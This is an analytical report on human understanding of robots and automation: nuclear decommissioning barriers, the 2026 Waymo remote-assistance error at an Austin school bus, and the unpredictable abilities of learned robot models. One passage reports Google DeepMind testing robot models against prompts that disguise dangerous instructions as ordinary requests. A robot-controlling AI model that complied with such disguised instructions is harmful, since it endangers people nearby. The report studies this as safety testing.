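| Rated trust | 5.90 | 4.88 | 5.74 |

Separate displays reduced the partners' understanding of each other but barely changed their trust. When the partners sat apart, their trust fell but their understanding barely changed. Explaining more to operators may therefore do little for their trust if something else, such as working alone, is lowering it. However, the ratings measured understanding of the partner and the shared task, not of how the robots worked.

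### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would help, often because it has raised too many false alarms. An example of disuse is an operator disabling the grating robot's automatic halt after too many needless stops.

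A robot arm in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, shows how misuse can arise. Its designers can program limits that stop the arm from reaching the glass window. But the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Supporting the Implementation of Robotics and Remote Systems in the Nuclear Back-End* (2025) notes that an arm holding a tool can reach further and could hit the glass despite the limits. An operator who had learned only that the arm can't touch the window would then be wrong. The report suggests using cameras to model whatever the arm is holding, so that the software can adjust the limits.

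Operators can also show good judgement by not using automation. The nuclear operators in the 2023 interviews let their robot arms follow pre-programmed paths through open space, but took over when the arm had to touch something. One gave the example of screwing in a nut, where the operator has to feel whether the thread has caught properly. Operators like these limit their use of automation because they understand the machine, so more training would not necessarily make them use it more.

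Misunderstanding can even speed up adoption. A manager who overestimates a robot may buy it quickly, and the operators may then leave it in a store room once they discover what it can't do. This would count as a success in a study that measured adoption by purchases, but not in one that used hours of use.

### What holds nuclear sites back

The nuclear industry has used remote machines since the 1940s. Most of its remote handling still relies on mechanical arms that copy the operator's hand movements and are very similar to a 1949 design. This fits the claim that poor understanding slows the adoption of robots, since such arms need little explanation. But they are also simple, familiar and already in place, and any of these could explain why sites prefer them to modern robots.

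In 2020, an expert group at the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, surveyed people about barriers to using robots for decommissioning and nuclear waste, and received 47 answers. The barrier that most respondents highlighted was reluctance to adopt "first-of-a-kind" technology. People in the industry talk about a "race to second place", in which people at each site would rather see a robot work at another nuclear site first.

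Respondents also named a lack of knowledge as a barrier, but the agency's 2023 report on the survey connects this mainly with missing data on performance, reliability and costs. A manager can lack such data about a robot that its operators understand well, so this answer does not necessarily support the claim. The survey also listed training needs, complexity and the supply of qualified operators as possible barriers, but the report's conclusions do not single them out. The ranking is only a rough guide because there were few answers and they varied considerably.

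The report gives several other reasons for slow adoption. Most industrial robots repeat the same task in a fixed setting, while old nuclear sites are cluttered and full of unknowns. Radiation makes a broken robot hard to repair, and many systems have failed because of the conditions they worked in. Decommissioning also earns no revenue, so only better safety or savings can justify a robot's cost. The Greifswald plant in Germany put up a special building for cutting up steam generators with remote tools, a large investment that makes sense only for a site with enough generators.

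Sites could share such costs by working together, but suitable partners can be hard to find. UKAEA (2025), the UK's fusion research body, writes that the first challenge in its joint robotics programme with TEPCO and Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority was to find partners with similar needs, schedules and budgets.

Certification is another obstacle. The agency's 2025 report, which draws on ten case studies, found that evidence from other industries may not satisfy a nuclear regulator, and that approval for one task may not extend to another. It also describes the software of autonomous robots as typically "impenetrable" to site staff and regulators, even when it involves no machine learning. Poor understanding probably does slow adoption here, among the people who approve the robot as well as those who operate it.

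Sites can sometimes get approval without solving that problem. In 2017, a robot at the Springfields nuclear site in England planned its own movements as it cut contaminated metal with a laser. It worked inside a laser-proof concrete cell that was much stronger than the robot, and a human operator could switch off the laser. People did not need to understand the planning software to be confident that the robot could not break through the wall.

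The survey and case studies therefore support the claim that sites hold back from adopting robots when managers and regulators lack evidence that a robot will work safely and be worth the money. This differs somewhat from the claim made in 2020. Operators' understanding may still play a part, but this evidence does not separate its effect from those of other factors.

One example is the burden of running several different kinds of robot. KHG gives each robot its own operator, which Kenan and colleagues describe as typical of real missions. Operators then don't have to learn every machine, but more staff are needed. At Sellafield, a nuclear site in England, researchers have proposed mapping old buildings with teams of robots. According to *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024), the safety case requires a human to oversee the robots, and that person may have to override their autonomous behaviour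 to get the data. A shortage of people who can do this work could well slow adoption, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) has begun studying how to train more of them. But a mixed fleet also needs more kinds of spare parts, more maintenance skills and more approvals, so slow adoption at a site with many different robots would not show that its operators were confused.

A site may also adopt robots before its operators understand them. The agency's 2025 report says that nuclear plants tend to find more uses for a robot after buying it, and that success has depended on making a person or group responsible for the robot. Sites with many robots might therefore have knowledgeable operators even if nobody considered that knowledge when deciding to buy. To tell whether understanding led to adoption or followed it, researchers would have to test operators before the robots arrived.

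## The Waymo remote assistance error in Austin, January 2026

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 driverless cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Germany's nuclear emergency service, by contrast, gives each robot its own operator. Waymo's agents answer requests from the software of one car after another and do not watch the cars continuously. On 12 January 2026, an agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus, and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding.

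### One question and one word

According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026), a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane at about 7:55 a.m. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction on the undivided road. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals to stop and stay stopped, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

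Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed, making six vehicles that passed the bus. There was no crash.

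The car had been right to stop and needed only to stay there until the bus retracted its arms. The preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No", or establish a probable cause. The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstated the investigators' findings. In September 2026, the NTSB's page on the incident still gave no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

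### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. When a car reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, for example, its software may send a human agent a question about which lane is closed. The agent can see live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recordings. The agent then answers the question or, in harder cases, proposes a path. The software checks this advice against its sensor data, then uses or rejects it.

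Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its software keeps driving while a request is open and usually resolves the question before an agent answers. The companies' letters differ most in how much their remote staff are allowed to do.

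| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool |
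| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or order short, slow moves | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Waymo's recovery tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at fixed steering angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### When the remote person drives

Tesla told Markey that its operators take direct control only rarely, after other measures have failed, and only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes under direct remote control. In July 2025, an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights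 the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston drove at 2 mph into a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope.

The three remote interventions in Tesla's crash reports do not give a crash rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene. Electrek points out that all three ended in a collision, but crash reports include only interventions that did. The cases do show that a remote driver needs a working sense of how the car responds to the controls and how delayed the video is, and must notice obstacles that the cameras may barely show.

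Someone who only gives advice doesn't need these skills, but may still determine what the car does next. Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The agent in Michigan could not have steered the car into a fence, so calling the agents drivers blurs a useful distinction between advising and steering. But Koopman is right that advice can have serious consequences, since the car in Austin was stopped until the agent replied.

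### Three errors that could produce a "No"

At least three different errors could explain the agent's answer, and the preliminary report does not indicate which one occurred.

| Possible error | What the agent might have believed | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceiving the scene | This is not a school bus, or its signals are off | A clearer or longer view of the bus |
| Misreading the question | It refers to another vehicle or other signals | A marker on the bus and plainer wording |
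| Misjudging the car's response | "No" will keep the car where it is | A display of what the car will do after each answer |

If the agent misperceived the scene, that would be a failure of situation awareness. The agent had not been following the car and had to make sense of the street quickly. Three vehicles had just driven between the Waymo and the bus, and may have briefly blocked the cameras' view. Four drivers had also gone past without stopping, so someone glancing at the screen might have concluded that the bus was not signalling.

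An agent who saw the bus correctly could still have misread the question. For example, the agent might have taken "active signals" to mean turn signals, or "this" to mean one of the passing vehicles. The agent and the people who wrote the prompt would then have lacked common ground about its wording.

Of the three errors, only misjudging the car's response involves a wrong mental model of the car. An agent who took the prompt as a request to drive on might have answered "No" to keep the car from moving. Another might have overtrusted the car, expecting it to wait until its own cameras showed the arms folded, and so looked at the bus less carefully.

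The agent might also have meant to answer "Yes" and pressed the wrong button. Waymo logs every interaction. Those logs and the agent's account may help the NTSB tell these explanations apart.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' replies, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff raised two other possible explanations: that the agent had no US driver's licence, or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems likely. The staff's complaint about licences concerned Waymo's agents overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. The delay could have been longer that morning, but the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, so the pictures would have had to be very late to mislead anyone about the signals.

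### What the agent could not tell from the question

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the software had correctly identified a school bus and lacked only the state of its lights, an agent who mistook it for a city bus would have answered "No" without considering the lights. The software could then have interpreted that answer as meaning the lights were off.

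The agent also could not tell from the wording how confident the software was, which evidence had prompted the request, or what the car would do after either answer. The 3D view may have shown that the software had detected a bus, but such a view does not necessarily show how certain each detection is. Waymo's software may request more context even when it could confidently proceed without it, so the agent could infer little from receiving a request.

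Some other companies give their agents more of this information. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Zoox's staff can see what the car's software detects and the actions it has planned. If the prompt in Austin had included the words "if no, the car will pass the bus", an agent who had misjudged the car's response might have noticed the mistake. But agents may come to approve plans out of habit, as some people probably did with the program that translated their typed reports.

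Narrow questions still have advantages. An agent can answer one in seconds, and with about 43 cars for every agent on duty, Waymo has little time for long exchanges. Delay also causes fewer problems when an agent answers a question than when an agent steers the car. Most importantly, an agent can accurately report what is in the picture without knowing how the software works. Waymo therefore does not have to teach every agent a full structural model of the car, and an agent's wrong model can do less harm.

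This advantage depends on the agent seeing the scene correctly and understanding the question as its designers did. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children crossing the road rather than just making it wait longer than it needs to. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus drives on. This would catch many careless or hasty mistakes, but both agents could easily misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

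### Why the car acted on a wrong answer

The companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His staff concluded that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance, which is fair, but the kind of advice matters. Waymo wrote in its letter that the software rejects unsafe path suggestions, and gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sensors can check whether a path is clear, but they are less useful for checking an agent's answer about flashing lights if the software requested help because it could not interpret the lights itself. The route past the bus may also have been clear, in which case a check for collisions alone would have found nothing wrong.

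Software that rejected advice more readily would cause other problems. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, published speculation about Waymo cars that got into difficulty during a power cut. One possibility was that the software would not accept anything the remote assistants could recommend. Designers have to decide which facts the car should accept on a remote assistant's word. An assistant who does not know what they chose may expect the car to reject an error that it will act on.

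It is also uncertain how much the "No" contributed, because Waymo's cars had earlier passed school buses for a different reason. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The behaviour first appeared with a software release in August 2025, so anyone who had learned how the cars behaved before that update might not have expected it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The filing does not mention remote assistance.

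Most of the school bus incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is meant to find the causes of the later incidents, and may show whether wrong answers from agents contributed to other incidents.

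### Who the agents are and how Waymo trains them

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The most senior agents, who handle collisions and talk to the police, are all in the United States. Their work can be very different from answering a yes-or-no question. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

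New agents attend lectures on the software's concepts and capabilities, watch experienced colleagues and practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and they retrain every six months. Waymo's letter does not say whether the training covers what a car will do after each possible answer. Waymo measures agents' accuracy and speed, which could encourage quick answers. Agents who make a mistake immediately lose certification and have to retrain, but only if somebody discovers the mistake. If a car drives away from a bus without hitting anyone, the agent may see no sign that the answer was wrong. In Austin, the bus had cameras that recorded passing vehicles.

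The German inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's voluntary guidance on remote assistance. One error soon afterwards does not show that the audit was careless. Outsiders cannot judge how rare such errors are, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, and Waymo also withheld its records of individual incidents.

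Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars are safe overall. At least four human drivers had also passed the same bus before the Waymo did. However, the crash rate does not include illegal passes of a school bus in which nobody is hit.

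### Proposed rules

Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance. They argued that agents should generally hold US driver's licences and that companies should set evidence-based limits on delay. Companies reported typical one-way delays ranging from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds from Motional's cars to its agents. Waymo's centres in the Philippines had a median of 250 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey also asked the regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

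Some state rules already exist, such as California's training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox's letter mentions. Licences and limits on delay may be sensible, particularly for remote driving, but they would probably not have changed the answer from Michigan. A rule aimed at such errors could require companies to report how often agents answer wrongly and to test whether agents know what the car will do with each answer.

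## Robots run by learned models: when the designers cannot list what the robot can do

A company can teach its remote staff what a vehicle will do after each answer only if its own engineers know. The first premise of the argument about remote robots was that the designer has a fuller model of the robot than the operator. This was true of the Predator's lever and the inspection robot's depth sensor, because someone had decided how each should work. But in many newer robots, a model trained on examples controls the movements, and its developers discover much of what it can do by trying it.

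### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces commands for a robot's motors. When an operator types "put the bracket in the left-hand tray", the network turns the words and the latest images into numbers and processes them together. It typically outputs a short series of target positions for the robot's joints. The robot moves towards these positions, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the job is done.

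The network learns to do this from demonstrations. As a roboticist explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its commands resemble the person's, without anyone writing a rule about brackets or trays.

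Longer jobs may need two models. Google DeepMind (2025) described a system in which a reasoning model plans the job and, for each step, sends an instruction in ordinary language to the action model that controls the arms. An operator's carefully worded request therefore goes to the reasoning model, which writes its own instructions for the action model.

If the inspection robot had learned to drive this way, and its training recordings showed people steering round gratings, it would probably steer round them too. Its engineers could not look up whether it would stop at wooden decking, because it would have no written rule for when to halt. They would have to test it on decking in different light. They could list every task they had trained and tested, but the robot might also manage tasks nobody had shown it, and fail at others that looked almost identical to those in its training.

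### Abilities that surprised the experts

General-purpose language models can now control robots, and their makers do not always advertise this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted its skill at using computers, including 3D modelling software. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the modelling examples led people to wonder whether the model could also control a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were remarkably good after five iterations. OpenAI may have known more than it announced, but people outside the company learned about the ability by trying it.

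The roboticist in Scientific American had devised challenges that he thought went beyond what humanoid robots could already do. He expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. He then visited the company Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots worked entirely from camera images, without force sensing. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

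He had reasoned from how such robots are built, as someone with a good structural model would. This reasoning gives the right answer about decking for the original inspection robot. But if a robot is run by a learned model, an operator who knows its sensors can tell what information it lacks, but not whether it has learned to work without that information.

### A 96 per cent success rate in a car factory

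*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. On those lines, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time and describes the project as a proof of concept.

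An operator could reasonably expect the robot to do well with similar brackets on the same line the next day. It is harder to judge how well, because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the robot had succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. If it had succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent.

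The definition of one success also matters. If the 96 per cent figure is for single brackets and failures are independent, a container that needs ten brackets would be completed without error only about two times in three. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes a reader making a similar point, that on an assembly line the remaining 4 per cent is what matters.

The operator would also want to know which 4 per cent fail. If the robot always dropped the same awkward bracket, a person could handle that bracket instead, much as workers using Marvin learned to overrule it on small circles. If the failures were random, the operator would have to check everything.

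The figure is even less informative about other work. Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, improved the model's performance with a few weeks of extra training. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the company's chief executive said that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. This is encouraging for a factory that can prepare a robot for one job, but an operator cannot assume the same result for a new job. In Google DeepMind's other tests, the same model served pastries with tongs every time but folded trousers only 40 per cent of the time.

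### Sixty-one successes in 100 attempts

A broader test shows that an average score can reveal little about performance on a single task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, such as the melody to play or the shelf to reach.

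The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. The published results imply roughly this breakdown for GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming that walking to the goal without moving a package counted as success.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor | 30 of 30 |
| Walking to a goal | 10 of 10 |
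| Chess, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants | 16 to 21 of 40 |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | 0 to 5 of 10 |
| Loading a washing machine | 0 of 10 |

An operator who expected a 61 per cent chance of success on every task would be badly wrong about at least six of the ten. The order of difficulty also differs from a person's. Somebody who can play any given melody and do sums on an abacus can nearly always put a dish in a rack, but across all the models, only five dishes reached the rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the machine.

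Because the scenes varied, the results are a better guide to performance in unfamiliar rooms than repeated attempts in one room would be. They still come from a simulation, and a model's ten scored attempts at a task all began from the same notes. A bad note written during practice could hurt all ten attempts, so another round of practice might produce quite different scores.

### Small changes in the task

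Google DeepMind's results for an earlier model, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, show how much success can vary between tasks that sound alike. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates for two versions of the Apollo robot with different hands.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
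| Picking something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking something up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

Someone who had watched the robot take out a bulb would probably expect it to be able to put one back. An engineer could explain afterwards that screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread first, but would have needed the test to learn that the difference between the two tasks was 56 percentage points. According to Humanoid.guide, Google DeepMind acknowledged that manipulation with several fingers remains challenging. This warning is fair, but an operator could not learn from it whether the robot is more likely to fail at inserting a bulb or removing one.

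Surroundings also matter. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements to avoid hazards as it works. 智东西 reports that it raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. Gains of that size mean that the robot failed to finish safely in many cases without the mechanism. But they are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since rises from 30 to 43 per cent and from 60 to 86 per cent are both increases of about 43 per cent.

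Wording can change whether a robot's model accepts an instruction. Google DeepMind wrote several hundred prompts that disguised dangerous instructions as ordinary requests. Its reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82 per cent of them, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent. Because the prompts were designed to get round the safeguards, these results do not show how often an operator's innocent rephrasing would confuse a robot.

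None of these comparisons isolates one cause. A shelf and a floor differ in height, what the camera sees and how far the robot must bend. The simulated humanoid's scenes changed the room, lighting and layout together, so an operator cannot tell which of them caused a failure. An operator would have to repeat the same task in the same place, changing only the lighting, to find out whether poor light was the cause.

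### The same model with different controls

An operator who knows which model runs a robot may still not know what the robot can do, because that can also depend on how the model is connected to it. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot in different ways. When the model worked from camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts on the harder of two object-selection tests. When it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25 per cent on the easier test. A conventional control program succeeded in 30 per cent on the harder test.

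Anthropic likewise found that how well language models controlled robots depended heavily on the method of control. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. "It runs on Astra" is therefore almost useless as a functional model, and an operator who moves between two robots that both run on Astra could easily expect too much of one of them.

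### Knowledge that goes out of date

Operators can learn from experience what a robot fails at, but that knowledge may soon be out of date. The company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Earlier models had failed to unfold a T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts, which would have convinced most people that these robots could not do it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded.

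Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar jump across five sets of robot tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old.

An operator's doubts about an old model can thus become undertrust after an update. An update can also make the robot worse at a familiar task, as it could for Marvin's workers. The developers of a learned model may not be able to tell operators exactly what changed, because they can compare the old and new versions only on the tasks they think to test.

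### What the designers still know

For a learned robot, premise 1 is still true of the machine around the model. Its builders know how far the arm reaches, how much the hand can carry, which sensors the robot lacks and what the emergency stop disconnects. An operator cannot safely learn any of this by trial. A stop that cuts power to the motors works whatever the network has learned, as the laser-proof cell at Springfields did. The mechanism that steers Gemini Robotics 2.5 away from people gives weaker assurance, because it makes accidents less likely without ruling them out.

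Developers can also know what was in the training data. If every demonstration took place under bright lights, they have reason to worry that the robot may fail in a dim basement. They have also seen the failures in their own tests, including those they never announced. This knowledge would help operators, and developers could put much of it in a manual as a list of tested tasks, conditions and success rates.

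Both the designers and the operator have to discover whether the robot can do a new task at a particular site. The operator may know more than the designers about this after three months of watching the robot work with wet floors, glare and awkwardly stacked boxes that the designers never tried. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page presents its models as a layer of intelligence for "any kind of robot", which leaves many combinations of robot, task and place for others to test. What the operator learns will help the next operator only if there is a way to record it and send it back.

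### Teaching a robot without knowing how it learns

Some robots also learn from the people who use them. These people may know what a robot can do today but be wrong about what it learns from a lesson. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, proposed a score for the gap between what a teacher thinks the robot has learned and what it has actually learned, and tested whether feedback based on that score would help.

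They recruited 150 people online to teach a virtual robot a puzzle like sudoku, with coloured shapes of different sizes in place of digits. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant showed the robot three pieces and typed, in no more than ten words, what the lesson was meant to teach. The robot learned only from the pieces. Three blue pieces taught it "blue", and three pieces of different colours taught it that colours could be unique. A language model compared the typed intention with what the robot had learned, and the program calculated a mismatch:

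mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended ÷ all concepts learned)

A score of 0 means that the robot learned only what the teacher intended, and 1 means that it learned none of it. The program based its feedback on the average score over the rounds so far.

The formula does not match one of the paper's examples, in which a teacher wants to teach both different shapes and different colours, but the pieces show only different colours. Richter and colleagues report the mismatch as 0.5, but their formula gives 0, because the one concept the robot learned was intended. To get 0.5, they would have to divide by the number of concepts the teacher intended.

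| Feedback, 50 people in each group | Concepts taught, out of 13 | Agreed they had a correct mental model, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the mismatch score | 10.52 (80.9%) | 2.06 |
| Only whether the robot had learned something | 9.54 (73.4%) | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 (68.3%) | 2.28 |

People who received the mismatch feedback taught significantly more than those who received none. Their lead over the second group was only just significant, and only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which detects a difference only in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

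Richter and colleagues concluded that the feedback had also improved teachers' understanding, citing how quickly the group that received it taught new concepts. But the feedback could have improved their teaching without improving their mental models, because it withheld praise when a lesson taught something by accident. Teachers could therefore drop bad lessons without working out why they were bad. Participants in all three groups mostly denied having a correct mental model, and the researchers acknowledged that they had found no improvement in explicit understanding. Self-ratings are a poor measure, as the nursing staff with the patrol robot showed, so a test with new pieces would have been more informative. Frustration was high in every group, at 4.3 or more out of 5.

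The method has a more basic limit for learned robots, because calculating the mismatch requires a complete list of the concepts the robot can learn. The virtual robot had such a list because its programmers had written it. A robot that learns from video has none, so the score could cover only the concepts its developers thought to include. Model reconciliation had the same problem when an operator blamed a compass that was not in the robot's planning model.

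### A robot that reports its own confidence

Even if neither the designer nor the operator can list what a robot can do, the robot might still be able to estimate its chances of succeeding at a given task. An operator would not need to understand the network to ask the robot to screw in a bulb and be told that it had about a one in three chance of success.

Some of the parts already exist. Google DeepMind designed its reasoning model to estimate its own progress and success. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a later version was 91.3 per cent accurate at finding key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average timing error of just under a second. Gemini 4 Argon can watch a video of a failed task and suggest the cause. CMOtech UK reports that Google DeepMind's safety tests include whether a robot asks for human help when uncertain.

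A robot that can recognise a full cup may still be unable to predict whether it will pour successfully. An operator deciding whether to send a robot into a building needs such predictions, and they are useful only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, the robot succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives an 80 per cent chance. Google's accuracy figure does not measure calibration. Developers could test it by having a robot estimate its chance of success before each of several hundred tasks in unfamiliar places, then comparing the estimates with the results.

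Even a fairly accurate monitor can tire operators with false alarms. Suppose a robot succeeds at 960 of 1,000 picks, and a program that checks each pick correctly identifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It would catch 36 of the 40 failures but also raise 96 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, so operators could easily start ignoring it.

A robot's confidence estimates are also likely to be least reliable where the operator needs them most, because conditions missing from the training data, such as the dim basement, can make the robot both move badly and misjudge its chance of success. A language model could make this worse by giving a fluent but false reason for a bad estimate. Imperfect estimates could still help with ordinary work if low ones usually preceded failures, because the operator would know which jobs to watch. At an unfamiliar site,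 a few supervised trials would give the operator evidence that does not depend on the robot's judgement of itself.
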